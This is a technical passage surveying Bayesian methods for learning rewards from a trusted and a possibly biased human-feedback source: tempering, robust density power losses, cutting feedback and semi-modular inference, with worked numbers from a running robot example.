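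The exact coarsened posterior is a belief posterior, because it conditions on an event in the ordinary way. This is compatible with McAlinn and Takanashi's theorem because the neighbourhoods around different possible data sets overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Raising the likelihood to a power approximates this posterior. Miller and Dunson derived this approximation for data with finitely many possible values, and they call its extension to other data heuristic.

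For normal data with noise σ and an expected shift of δ, they suggest α ≈ 2σ²/δ². In the running example both are 1, so α = 2. The learner trusts the comparisons, so it coarsens only the corrections. The 100 corrections then carry the weight of 1.96, and the joint mean is 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 10,000 corrections the mean is still 0.07, whereas a fixed η of 0.1 would have raised it to 0.98. Collecting four times as much data from both sources now helps too. The mean falls to 0.02 because the comparisons gain precision and the corrections gain hardly any. Reznik's best power follows nearly the same rule, but caps the corrections at the weight of one answer instead of two.

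Both rules depend on a guess about the size of the bias. Assuming a shift of only 0.2 gives α = 50 and a mean of 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.83 that excludes the true value. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that they used the true size of the error to choose α in one of their simulations, which fitted a straight line to 10,000 observations of slightly curved data. The ordinary 95% intervals were far from the true values for three of six coefficients, while the coarsened intervals contained all six. One coarsened interval was much wider than necessary, because coarsening widens intervals even where the model is right.

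### A loss that discounts comparisons one by one

Tempering applies the same power to every answer from the suspect source. If a few labels are badly wrong and the rest are sound, it weakens both and leaves their relative influence unchanged. This is a serious limitation with log loss because, as Jewson explains, −log p grows without limit as an observation becomes less probable under the model. A few observations with almost no probability under the model can therefore dominate the fit.

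Generalized Bayes allows other losses, including ones that limit this influence. A common choice is based on the density power divergence, which Basu and co-workers introduced in 1998. It is also called the β-divergence, but here its index is κ, to keep it apart from the rationality coefficient. For an answer y, the loss is

ℓ(y; θ) = −p(y | θ)^κ / κ + [Σ p(y′ | θ)^(1+κ)] / (1 + κ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. As κ approaches 0, this becomes log loss plus a constant.

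In a Bradley–Terry comparison with β = 1, let d be the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, and let s = σ(d) be the probability of the recorded choice. The loss is then

ℓ(d) = −s^κ / κ + [s^(1+κ) + (1 − s)^(1+κ)] / (1 + κ).

Since the derivative of s with respect to d is s(1 − s), the rate at which the loss falls as d rises is

−dℓ/dd = (1 − s) · [s^κ · (1 − s) + s · (1 − s)^κ].

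For log loss the same quantity is 1 − s, so the square bracket is a weight that the loss automatically applies to each comparison. At κ = 1 this weight is 2s(1 − s), which goes to zero as the recorded choice becomes very improbable.

The table shows how strongly one answer pulls on the estimate when it contradicts the current estimate of which option is better.

| Current reward gap against the recorded choice | Log loss | Tempered log loss, η = 0.5 | Density power loss, κ = 1 |
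|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The weight is the same for s and 1 − s, so it discounts both surprising and unsurprising answers about a pair with a clear winner. Unsurprising answers already had almost no influence on the estimate, so in practice the weight mainly reduces the influence of surprising ones. But if all the answers concern a single pair, they share the same weight, which cancels. The best estimate is then log(k/(n − k)), as for log loss. The robust loss can help only when several pairs share reward parameters, so that sound answers to some pairs can expose errors in others.

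Suppose the reward gap in a pair is θx, where x is the known difference in some feature, and the true θ is 1. People compare 100 close pairs with x = 1 and pick the better option 73 times, as the model predicts. They also compare 100 lopsided pairs with x = 6, where the better option should win almost every time, but careless clicks reverse ten answers. Log loss gives an estimate of 0.41, because only a small θ makes ten such errors plausible. Tempering with any η also gives 0.41 if the prior is flat and there is no other source. The density power loss with κ = 1 gives 0.95.

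The learner can put this loss into the exponential to get a full posterior. As Jewson points out, a loss, unlike a probability, has an arbitrary scale, so the learner still needs a weight in front of it. The index κ determines which answers lose influence, and the weight determines how much the source counts overall.

### Scattered errors and shared biases

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, adapt the density power divergence to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of multilingual conversations and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter model won 63% of the time when trained with their loss and 58% with ordinary DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter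 model, the figures were 65% and 60%.

Their training loss uses only the recorded answer, whereas the loss derived above sums over both possible answers. They acknowledge that this is a coarse approximation. At their default index of 2, the loss for a recorded choice with probability s becomes 2s³ − 3s², and the losses for an answer and its reverse always add to −1. A loss with a constant sum like this is called symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies such losses for learning from comparisons, which it treats as a form of binary classification.

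Symmetry gives strong protection against random flips. If a fraction ε of labels is reversed at random, the expected loss ℓ becomes (1 − 2ε)ℓ − ε, which has the same minimizer for any ε below one half. But a symmetric loss can lose the size of a reward difference d. When people pick A 80 times out of 100, the loss of Fujisawa and colleagues keeps falling as d grows without limit, whereas the exact density power loss is smallest at d = 1.39. Combining this source with a trusted one requires the size of the difference as well as its direction.

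Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the true reward makes flipped labels very improbable. This is plausible for careless clicks on easy pairs, but it fails for close pairs, where a wrong label looks like an ordinary one, and when most people share the same mistake.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depended on response length, which taught the model to prefer shorter responses. They tested Dr. DPO, an earlier robust variant that gives less weight to comparisons the current model makes improbable. Once the length-based flips reached 20% of labels, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. A likely reason is that the model can learn a rule about length, after which the flipped labels are no longer improbable and some of the correct labels become improbable. The performance of Cho and colleagues' own method declined more gradually.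 It nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most weakens its preferences on average, and gives less weight to comparisons whose preference collapses under the nudge. But even in this test, the biased labels were mixed in with many sound ones.

When a whole source shares a bias, it may contain no accurate answers that would reveal the error. In the running example, the density power loss applied to the corrections alone gives an estimate of 1, just as log loss does. Adding the comparisons helps little more than it does under log loss. With κ = 1, and with the loss scaled to have the same curvature at its minimum as log loss, the joint estimate is 0.798, compared with 0.8 under log loss. A bias of one standard deviation is obvious in the average of 100 corrections but unremarkable in any single one, and the density power loss downweights corrections individually. If the bias were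 five standard deviations, nearly every correction would be far from what the comparisons imply, and the joint estimate would be 0.04, compared with 4 under log loss. A robust loss can therefore handle a very large shared bias if the trusted source is informative enough to keep the estimate from shifting toward the biased source.

Biases in preference data often do not show up as surprising labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that rely on surface cues because those cues predict which response people chose in the training data. Its remedy is to estimate how upweighting each training pair would change the model's loss on a separate benchmark, then solve for the weights that would move the benchmark results towards a chosen target. The information about what is wrong comes from the benchmark, so the method does not look for surprising labels in the biased data.

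## Keeping the suspect source away from the reward parameters

Tempering and robust losses reduce a suspect source's influence on the reward parameters, θ, while cutting removes it completely. With a cut, the learner uses the suspect source only to infer the source parameters, b, which appear only in that source's model and might describe the size of its bias.

### The feedback term

Statisticians call each part of such a model a module. The first module here contains the prior p(θ) and the likelihood of the trusted data, p(D1 | θ). The second contains a prior for the source parameters, p(b | θ), and the likelihood of the suspect data, p(D2 | θ, b). Ordinary Bayes multiplies all four. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, rearrange the product to show how the second module affects θ:

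p(θ, b | D1, D2) = p(θ | D1, D2) · p(b | D2, θ),

p(θ | D1, D2) ∝ p(θ | D1) · p(D2 | θ),

where p(D2 | θ) = ∫ p(D2 | θ, b) p(b | θ) db.

The factor p(D2 | θ) is the feedback term. It is the probability of the suspect data at a given θ, averaged over b, and D2 affects the learner's view of θ only through this term. Dropping it leaves p(θ | D1), and putting that back into the first line gives the cut posterior:

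p_cut(θ, b | D1, D2) = p(θ | D1) · p(b | D2, θ).

The second factor is the same as in the full posterior, so b still depends on θ, and the uncertainty about θ carries over to b. A cruder method computes a single estimate of θ from D1, then estimates b as if that estimate were exact. Jacob and colleagues describe the cut as a probabilistic version of this two-step method.

If the suspect source's model has no parameters of its own, the feedback term is the whole likelihood of D2. Cutting is then the same as discarding the source, or tempering it with η = 0. A cut is useful only when the goal includes estimating something besides θ.

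Yu, Nott and Smith (2021) proved in *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* that the cut posterior has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full posterior among all joint distributions in which θ has the distribution p(θ | D1).

### The running example with a bias parameter

Suppose the learner in the running example allows for a bias b in the corrections. It models each correction as θ + b plus noise and gives b a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. This prior is much too narrow, because the true bias is 1.

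Once the learner averages over b, the mean of the 100 corrections measures θ with a variance of 0.01 from noise and 0.01 from possible bias. The feedback term is therefore a normal curve centred on 1 with precision 50. Under full Bayes,

mean of θ = (25 · 0 + 50 · 1) / 75 = 0.667, standard deviation = 1 / √75 ≈ 0.115.

The 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.89 and excludes the true value of 0. Under the cut, θ keeps the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.2 estimated from the comparisons.

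Given θ, b has the same distribution under both methods. The corrections exceed θ by 1 − θ on average, and the prior and the data are equally precise about b, so b has a mean of (1 − θ)/2 and a standard deviation of 0.071. Averaging this over each method's distribution for θ gives the first two rows of the table. The last two rows are for a prior on b that is ten times as wide.

| Method | Prior standard deviation of b | θ: mean (standard deviation) | b: mean (standard deviation) |
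|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes | 0.1 | 0.667 (0.115) | 0.167 (0.091) |
| Cut | 0.1 | 0 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.122) |
| Full Bayes | 1 | 0.038 (0.196) | 0.95 (0.218) |
| Cut | 1 | 0 (0.2) | 0.99 (0.222) |

With the narrow prior, the cut still misestimates b, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.74 that excludes the true bias of 1. But the bad prior can no longer affect θ. Increasing the number of corrections to 1,000 raises the cut's estimate of b to 0.91, with an interval that includes 1, but moves the full Bayes estimate of θ further from the truth, to 0.78.

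With the wide prior, full Bayes does almost as well as the cut. In this example, adding b has exactly the same effect on θ as tempering the corrections with η = 1/(1 + n2·v), where v is the prior variance of b. The narrow prior gives η = 0.5, and the wide prior gives η = 1/101, the best tempering weight in Reznik's analysis.

*Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Bayarri, Berger and Liu, 2009) examined simple cases in which suspect information has too much influence. According to *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models* (Tan, Nott and Frazier, 2025), one of these cases had the same structure as the running example and led to two conclusions. First, a prior that wrongly assumes a small bias lets the biased data pull the estimate of θ away from the truth. Second, unless the prior is narrow, even a very large biased sample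 hardly reduces the uncertainty about θ. In the table, 100 corrections reduce the standard deviation of θ only from 0.2 to 0.196 when the prior for b is wide. Full Bayes therefore gains much from the corrections only when the learner is confident that their bias is small, which is also when a mistake about the bias does the most harm.

### Two designs for a reward learner

A reward learner could use a cut in two ways, and they differ in whether b affects what the system does.

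In one design, b describes the people who gave the feedback, and the system acts on θ alone. In the running example, a developer could see from the estimate of b that the corrections favor avoiding edges by about 0.5 more than the comparisons justify. The developer could then ask whether these people know that the ground is firm. The learner could also use b to interpret later feedback from the same people.

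The source parameter could also be a rationality coefficient, β. Calibrating β requires a known reward, which the trusted source supplies, at least approximately, under a cut. If the trusted data put option A one unit above option B, and people in the suspect source pick A 60 times out of 100, the implied β is about 0.41. But if the two options are equally good, people's choices between them give no information about β.

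In the other design, b contains reward weights that the trusted source does not cover. Suppose the edge runs beside a flowerbed and every correction moves the robot away from both, but the comparisons never involved flowerbeds. Then θ is how much people dislike the edge, b is how much they dislike the robot crossing flowerbeds, and the corrections measure θ + b. If people mind neither, both true values are 0, and the corrections average 1 only because the people who gave them feared a fall.

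The arithmetic is the same as in the table, but the robot now acts on b as well. With the narrow prior, full Bayes gives false penalties of 0.667 to the edge and 0.167 to the flowerbed, while the cut gives no penalty to the edge and 0.5 to the flowerbed. With the wide prior, the cut attributes nearly the whole error to the flowerbed, so the robot will take long detours around flowers that nobody minds it crossing. In this design, the cut protects only the weights in θ. It can make the other weights worse, because the second step attributes to b whatever θ does not explain.

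A learner could reduce this problem by including both a bias parameter and the extra reward weights in b. It would then need corrections that distinguish the bias from the extra weights, such as corrections made on flat ground, where nobody would fear a fall.

### From a software function to a definition

Pharmacologists were early users of cuts. Jacob and colleagues explain that pharmacologists' models often combine a fairly well-understood account of what the body does to a drug with a less reliable one of what the drug does to the body. Researchers did not want errors in the second part to distort the first. BUGS, a family of programs for Bayesian analysis, provided a cut function for such cases. Carmona and Nicholls quote the BUGS manual's description of the function, which "acts as a kind of valve".

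The BUGS programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates a posterior by a long chain of random draws, each starting from the one before. In Gibbs sampling, one form of MCMC, the program redraws each parameter in turn, given the current values of the others. The cut function leaves the suspect likelihood out of the step that redraws θ but keeps it in the step that redraws b.

This works if the program can draw b exactly from p(b | D2, θ). Usually it can't, so it proposes a small move from the current b and accepts or rejects it. One such move is not enough to bring b to the right distribution for the new θ, and θ changes again in the next round without regard to b, so the distribution of b stays wrong. Plummer (2015) showed in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* that the algorithm in OpenBUGS therefore does not converge to a well-defined distribution, and that its answer depends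 on how the program proposes moves.

The effect can be large. Suppose a program for the running example draws a fresh θ each round, moves b only a tenth of the way towards its correct centre, and adds just enough noise that b would reach the right distribution if θ stayed fixed. The program gives b a standard deviation of 0.074 instead of the correct 0.122, however long it runs. A different step size would give a different answer.

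Plummer also wrote down the two-module model and defined the cut posterior by the formula above, so the definition no longer depended on a particular program.

### Computing the cut posterior

Even with an explicit formula, sampling is difficult. Written out in full, the cut posterior is

p_cut(θ, b | D1, D2) ∝ p(θ) · p(D1 | θ) · p(b | θ) · p(D2 | θ, b) / p(D2 | θ).

An ordinary MCMC program that samples θ and b jointly would need to compute the denominator at every θ it visits. The denominator is an integral over all values of b, which rarely has a closed form outside simple cases such as the running example. The full posterior is easier to sample because it has no such denominator.

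Nested sampling avoids the integral. For a full cut, Carmona and Nicholls's version works as follows:

1. Run MCMC on the trusted data alone and keep N1 draws of θ.
2. For each draw, hold θ fixed and run a separate chain for b on the suspect data for N2 steps.
3. Keep only the last b from each chain and pair it with its θ.

θ is fixed within each inner chain, so the denominator is constant and the program can ignore it. In the running example, a draw of θ = −0.2 gives b values around 0.6, and θ = 0.2 gives values around 0.4. Together, the pairs of θ and b reproduce the cut posterior.

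The drawback is the amount of computation. With 1,000 draws of θ and 500 steps each, the program updates b half a million times, although the inner chains can run in parallel. If the suspect source is demonstrations, each update may also require the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, which is slow to compute. The inner chains must also run long enough for the effect of their starting points to fade. Jacob and co-workers later addressed this last problem by running chains in pairs that eventually meet and then stay together, which lets the program remove the bias from stopping early.

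*Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2022) offers a shortcut for large samples, which replaces each inner chain with a single draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on θ.

Variational inference avoids sampling by searching a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the target. Yu and colleagues first fit a distribution for θ to the trusted data and freeze it. They then fit a conditional distribution for b that brings the joint distribution of θ and b as close as possible to the full posterior. Because of their result about closeness, this second fit approximates the cut posterior, and it does not require computing p(D2 | θ). They report that the method is about ten times faster than MCMC. But if the chosen family treats θ and b as independent, the approximation understates the uncertainty about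 b. In the running example, it would give b a standard deviation of 0.071, the same as plugging in a single value of θ.

These methods generally assume that one analyst has the data and models for both modules. The method in Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, needs only a set of draws θ1, …, θN from the trusted analysis. It trains a neural network that takes a value of θ and some random noise and returns a value of b. The network defines a distribution q(b | θ), and training minimises

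(1/N) · Σ KL(q(b | θi) ‖ p(b | D2, θi)).

The unknown p(D2 | θi) adds only a constant to each term, so it does not affect training. After training, one pass through the network for each θi gives a sample from the approximate cut posterior. The calculation uses draws of θ but never the trusted data themselves, so a company with confidential comparisons could publish its draws, and another group could use them to study its own corrections. But in Song and colleagues' theory, the upper bound on the network size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of parameters in θ. That could be a serious obstacle for reward functions with many weights, unless real problems are much easier than the worst case.

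### Whether cutting is a coherent update

The cut posterior departs from Bayes' rule, but Carmona and Nicholls show that it fits the loss-based updating of Bissiri and colleagues. They use the loss

l(θ, b) = −log p(D1 | θ) − log p(D2 | θ, b) + log p(D2 | θ).

The first two terms are ordinary log loss, and the third cancels the feedback. Multiplying the prior by the exponential of −l gives the cut posterior. This update is provably coherent, so updating on the data in batches gives the same result as updating on all of it at once.

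Frazier and Nott report that Nicholls and co-workers noticed in 2022 that the loss is not additive, although the original theory requires it to be. The third term for all the suspect data differs from the sum of the terms calculated separately for each batch, because earlier batches change the learner's distribution for b. Nicholls and co-workers extended the theory to losses in which each new term may depend on the data already seen.

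Suppose the 100 corrections arrive in two batches of 50, each with a mean of 1. If the learner calculates the third term for the second batch from its updated distribution for b, θ stays at 0 and b reaches 0.5, as before. If it reuses the original prior for b instead, the term cancels more influence on θ than the corrections had. The estimate of θ then moves to −2, with a standard deviation of 0.35, although the corrections should not have affected it.

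### More modules and other losses

A reward learner may have more than two sources and trust them to different degrees. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) formally defines a module for such cases. A module is a chosen set of observations, together with the parameters and other data needed to make inferences about them without using anything outside the module. The analyst ranks the modules by priority and repeatedly splits the model in two. For example, a learner could infer θ from comparisons, then the source parameters of ratings given θ, and finally those of corrections given everything inferred so far. The order matters when ratings and corrections share parameters, such as one for a false belief held by the person who gave both.

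Modules can divide a single data set. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, simulated 100 groups of ten observations, with one group's true mean far outside the range its prior allowed. Under the full posterior, this conflict also distorted the estimate of that group's noise level. Cutting the model so that only the scatter within each group could inform its noise level made the estimates more accurate. A reward learner could likewise judge each rater's reliability by the consistency of their answers, ignoring how unusual their average opinion is.

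Frazier and Nott allow a separate loss and weight for each module, so a learner could keep the ordinary likelihood for the comparisons and use the density power loss for the corrections in the second module. The robust loss would limit the effect of scattered careless answers on b, while the cut would protect θ from a bias that all the corrections share.

### What a cut costs

The most obvious drawback of the cut is wider uncertainty. If the bias in the corrections were small enough for the narrow prior, full Bayes would correctly give θ a standard deviation of 0.115. The cut would still give 0.2, and the learner would need 75 comparisons instead of 25 to reach 0.115. Carmona and Nicholls point out that when the trusted data contain little information about θ, a limited amount of suspect information may reduce the uncertainty without adding much bias, so they argue for cutting only partly.

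The result is also harder to interpret. Frazier and Nott note that the cut posterior is not the posterior of a generative model, which would give a single joint account of how the parameters and data arose. Under the learner's own model, corrections with a mean of 1 are evidence that θ is above 0. The learner uses them to infer b but ignores what they imply about θ. In McAlinn and Takanashi's terms, its distribution is a decision posterior, not a belief. As a result, it predicts the suspect data poorly. With the narrow prior, the cut predicts an average correction of θ + b = 0.5 and full Bayes predicts 0.83, while the observed average is 1. A developer who compared the two methods by how well they predict new corrections would choose full Bayes, even though its estimate of θ is worse.

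A cut also depends entirely on the trusted source. Suppose people do dislike edges, so that the true θ is 1, and the comparisons are wrong. With the same data, the cut would again give θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It would also attribute a bias of 0.5 to corrections that were accurate. More corrections would not change the estimate of θ, and more comparisons would only make the learner more confident in it. Full Bayes with the narrow prior would at least move the estimate to 0.667. The choice of which source to trust has to be based on information from outside the calculation, such as which group of people had inspected the ground.

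The prior for θ must also be sound, because the suspect data can no longer correct it. Tan and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 20 reliable observations and 1,000 biased ones. The true θ and the true bias were both 5, and the prior for the bias was too narrow. With a vague prior for θ, the 95% intervals for θ contained the true value 94% of the time under the cut and 81% under full Bayes. With a prior for θ wrongly centred on 10, coverage fell to 81% under the cut and 43% under full Bayes.

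To reduce this dependence, Tan and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the prior with one based on the Rényi divergence, a family that includes Kullback–Leibler as a limiting case. At the most robust setting they tried, the cut's average error for θ under the bad prior fell from 0.24 to 0.07. The 95% intervals then contained the true value in essentially every data set, so they were wider than necessary.

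## Letting the suspect source inform the reward a little

A cut discards all the suspect source's information about the reward parameters, θ, which is wasteful if the source's model is only slightly wrong. Carmona and Nicholls introduced semi-modular inference to use some of this information. The influence parameter, γ, controls how much is used. Setting γ = 0 gives the cut posterior, and γ = 1 gives the full posterior.

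### Two stages and a throwaway copy

In the first stage, the learner infers θ together with a temporary copy of the source parameters, b̃, and raises the suspect likelihood to the power γ:

p_γ(θ, b̃ | D1, D2) ∝ p(θ) · p(D1 | θ) · p(b̃ | θ) · p(D2 | θ, b̃)^γ.

It keeps the distribution of θ and throws b̃ away. In the second stage, it learns b afresh from the suspect data at full strength:

p_smi(θ, b | D1, D2) = p_γ(θ | D1, D2) · p(b | D2, θ).

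At γ = 0, the suspect likelihood becomes 1, so θ depends on the trusted data alone. At γ = 1, averaging over b̃ gives the whole feedback term, p(D2 | θ), which produces the full posterior. Nested sampling still works, but the outer chain now draws θ and b̃ from the first-stage distribution. Carmona and Nicholls estimate that trying about 20 values of γ in parallel takes roughly ten times as long as one ordinary Bayesian run.

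In the running example, with the narrow prior for b (standard deviation 0.1), the 100 corrections at γ = 0.1 carry as much information as ten. Their mean then measures θ with a variance of 0.1 from noise and 0.01 from possible bias, which is a precision of 1/0.11, or about 9.1. Hence

mean of θ = (25 · 0 + 9.1 · 1) / 34.1 = 0.267, standard deviation = 1 / √34.1 ≈ 0.171.

| Method | θ: mean (standard deviation) | b: mean (standard deviation) |
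|---|---|---|
| Cut (γ = 0) | 0 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.122) |
| Semi-modular, γ = 0.1 | 0.267 (0.171) | 0.367 (0.111) |
| Semi-modular, γ = 0.5 | 0.571 (0.131) | 0.214 (0.096) |
| Full Bayes (γ = 1) | 0.667 (0.115) | 0.167 (0.091) |
| Power posterior, γ = 0.1 | 0.267 (0.171) | 0.067 (0.097) |

The last row shows the first stage alone, which is a plain power posterior. It gives θ the same distribution as semi-modular inference, so Carmona and Nicholls advise stopping there if only θ matters. But it also weakens the evidence the corrections provide about their own bias, b. It estimates the bias at 0.067, which would lead a developer to think that the corrections and comparisons nearly agreed. The second stage raises the estimate to 0.367, still far below the true bias of 1 because the prior for b is too narrow. At γ = 0 the power posterior ignores the corrections, so b stays at its prior mean of 0.

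Learning b at full strength does harm if b is the flowerbed penalty from the previous section. The true penalty is 0, but the second stage raises the estimate from 0.067 to 0.367.

Halving γ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean of θ only from 0.667 to 0.571, because a smaller γ inflates the variance from noise but not the variance from possible bias. For the same reason, 10,000 corrections at γ = 0.1 would give θ a mean of 0.78, almost the same as under full Bayes.

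### Trading bias against variance

According to Frazier and Nott, a partial cut might do better than either a full cut or the full posterior when the suspect model is only moderately wrong, because it gets some of the full posterior's reduction in variance with less bias.

How well this works depends on the size of the bias. The table gives the root mean squared error of the posterior mean of θ if the running example were repeated many times with fresh data. The prior for b is narrow throughout.

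| True bias of the corrections | Cut | γ = 0.1 | Full Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The cut ignores the corrections when it estimates θ, so its error doesn't depend on their bias. Full Bayes is best when the bias is as small as the prior expects, and γ = 0.1 is best when the bias is 0.3. With the running example's actual bias of 1, γ = 0.1 is worse than the cut. The best γ for that bias is about 0.01, and it reduces the typical error only from 0.200 to 0.196. Partial cutting is therefore most useful when the bias is about as large as the trusted source's uncertainty. Frazier and Nott formalised the trade-off in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023).

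### What Carmona and Nicholls found

Carmona and Nicholls tested their method on simulated data with the same structure as the running example. Each of 1,000 data sets had 25 reliable observations with a noise standard deviation of 2, and 50 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a bias of 1. The prior for the bias was too optimistic, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For each data set, they chose the γ with the best predictive score.

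The chosen γ lay strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of the data sets. The semi-modular estimate of θ was closer to the truth than the cut estimate in 46% of data sets, equally close in 53.8% and further away in 0.2%. The ties are presumably cases where the chosen γ gave the cut itself. The cut beat full Bayes in 61.7% of data sets. Learning the bias b afresh also helped, giving an estimate with a lower mean squared error than the throwaway copy.

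These results are somewhat optimistic because the score used the true data distribution, which a real learner doesn't know. The possible gain from a single fixed γ was also modest. The best value in this design, about 0.03, gives the posterior mean of θ a mean squared error of 0.138, compared with 0.160 for the cut posterior and 0.204 for full Bayes.

The method made more difference in an archaeological example about farming around the first cities of Mesopotamia. The level of manuring was missing for about half of the observations. A suspect module related manuring to settlement size, and the question was whether that relation was negative. The manure levels correspond to θ, and the effect of settlement size corresponds to b. The cut fills in the missing levels without using settlement size, which adds noise and shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. The odds that the effect was negative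 were 5.5 to 1 under the cut but 117 to 1 at γ = 0.82, the value with the best predictive score. Nobody knows the true effect, so this doesn't show that the larger figure is more accurate.

A third example used data on human papillomavirus (HPV) and cervical cancer from 13 populations. The trusted module described infection rates, and the suspect module related those rates to cancer cases. The cut predicted infections best and full Bayes predicted cancer cases best, with no intermediate value of γ best for either. The choice of γ therefore depended entirely on which data the analyst wanted to predict. In reward learning, the analyst faces the same choice between predicting comparisons and predicting corrections.

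### Other ways to cut partly

Later versions keep the second stage but change how the learner infers θ. In *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022), Nicholls, Lee and colleagues average over b first and then raise the whole feedback term to the power γ. In the running example, this discounts the possible bias as well as the noise. At γ = 0.1, the precision of the feedback term falls from 50 to 5, and θ has a mean of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.183. With 10,000 corrections, the mean rises only to 0.28, compared with 0.78 for the original version.

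However, this version has no throwaway copy to sample, so nested sampling fails. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) shows that the two versions approach each other as both samples grow in proportion. They are still quite different at the sample sizes in the running example, so a value of γ that works in one may not work in the other.

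*Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference* (Chakraborty, Nott and colleagues, 2022) instead mixes the two finished posteriors for θ, with weight γ on the full one and 1 − γ on the cut one. The method was designed for models that can simulate data but whose likelihoods are too hard to compute. In the running example, γ = 0.1 gives θ a mean of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.278, which is wider than either posterior alone. The mixture has a large hump around 0 and a small one around 0.667. This fits the assumption that the suspect model is either sound or useless, whereas tempering treats every correction as slightly informative.

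Chakraborty and colleagues applied the mixture to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 2010 to 2017. They wanted to protect the parameters that describe sudden jumps in price. They chose the largest γ at which the result did not conflict with the cut, which was 0.41 for one model and 0.01 for a simpler one. In the simpler model, the cut implied fewer jumps, of less variable size, than the full posterior. Despite this disagreement about θ, the two posteriors predicted almost equally well. On 250 days of held-out returns, the average log score was −0.670 for the cut and −0.690 for the full posterior, a difference that Chakraborty and colleagues consider minor in practice.

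In the first stage, Lee and colleagues replace the suspect source's log loss with the robust density power loss described earlier, multiplied by γ. This limits how much careless corrections affect θ, but they still affect b as much as before because the second stage uses the ordinary likelihood.

One test of the combination used simulated sequences of hidden states, some of which were known. The fitted model assumed equal noise everywhere, but the noise was lower where the states were unknown. The combined method did better than full Bayes, the cut and the robust loss with γ fixed at 1, but it was almost indistinguishable from using γ alone. The only error was in the assumed noise level, so there were few stray observations for a robust loss to discount. When the noise was equal everywhere, as the model assumed, full Bayes predicted better than semi-modular inference.

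### Separate influence parameters for several sources

When a learner uses three or more feedback types, some may be less trustworthy than others. The learner can give each suspect source j its own influence parameter, γ_j, and raise that source's likelihood to the power γ_j in the first stage. It then learns each source's own parameters from that source's data, using the untempered likelihood.

Suppose the learner in the running example also has 100 ratings of θ. They have the same noise and the same narrow bias prior as the corrections, but average only 0.1. Applying a γ of 0.1 to both sources gives θ a mean of 0.232 and a standard deviation of 0.152. Cutting the corrections and using the ratings at full strength gives a mean of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.115. The second estimate is closer to the truth and more precise because the learner no longer has to discount good ratings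 to discount bad corrections.

*Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (Kock, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with one influence parameter per module. A copula model gives each of several quantities its own distribution, called a marginal, and uses a function called a copula to describe how the quantities vary together. Kock and colleagues trust the copula but doubt some of the marginals.

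Estimating the copula requires knowing where each observation falls within its own distribution, such as at the 90th percentile. This position comes from the fitted marginal when γ_j = 1 and only from the observation's rank in the data when γ_j = 0. Values in between blend the two. Unlike Carmona and Nicholls's method, this one doesn't raise a likelihood to a power, and the data still inform a marginal's parameters in the first stage even when γ_j = 0.

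Kock and colleagues proved that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a point that can depend on the influence parameters. They argue the same is true of Carmona and Nicholls's method. Even in large samples, influence parameters can therefore affect the posterior's location as well as its width, so a bad choice can lead to a confident wrong answer.

In the running example, if the model omits b, the mean of θ still depends on the tempering weight however much data the learner collects, as long as the data from both sources grow in proportion. Adding b makes the mean approach 0 for every γ, because b can describe a constant bias exactly. The choice of γ continues to matter in large samples only if the suspect source's model has the wrong form.

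Separate parameters can also have side effects. Kock and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 observations on two quantities, and fitted the right kind of marginal distribution to one and the wrong kind to the other. Reducing the wrong marginal's influence improved the estimates of that marginal and of the copula, which describes how the quantities are related, but made the estimate of the correct marginal slightly worse. The full posterior had underestimated how closely the quantities were related, which happened to limit the wrong marginal's effect on the correct one. In reward learning, the sources are linked through θ, so changing γ for corrections also changes the estimated bias of the ratings.

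In the same simulation, setting both parameters strictly between 0 and 1 gave a better overall fit than any of the four combinations of cutting and not cutting. Choosing among such combinations quickly becomes impractical as the number of suspect modules grows, since ten modules allow 1,024 combinations. Continuous parameters allow partial cuts and make the search easier for a numerical optimiser, but each setting still needs its own posterior. Carmona and Nicholls, in *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors* (2022), and Battaglia, Carmona and colleagues, in *Amortising over hyperparameters in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2024), reduce this computation by training one approximation that covers many settings.

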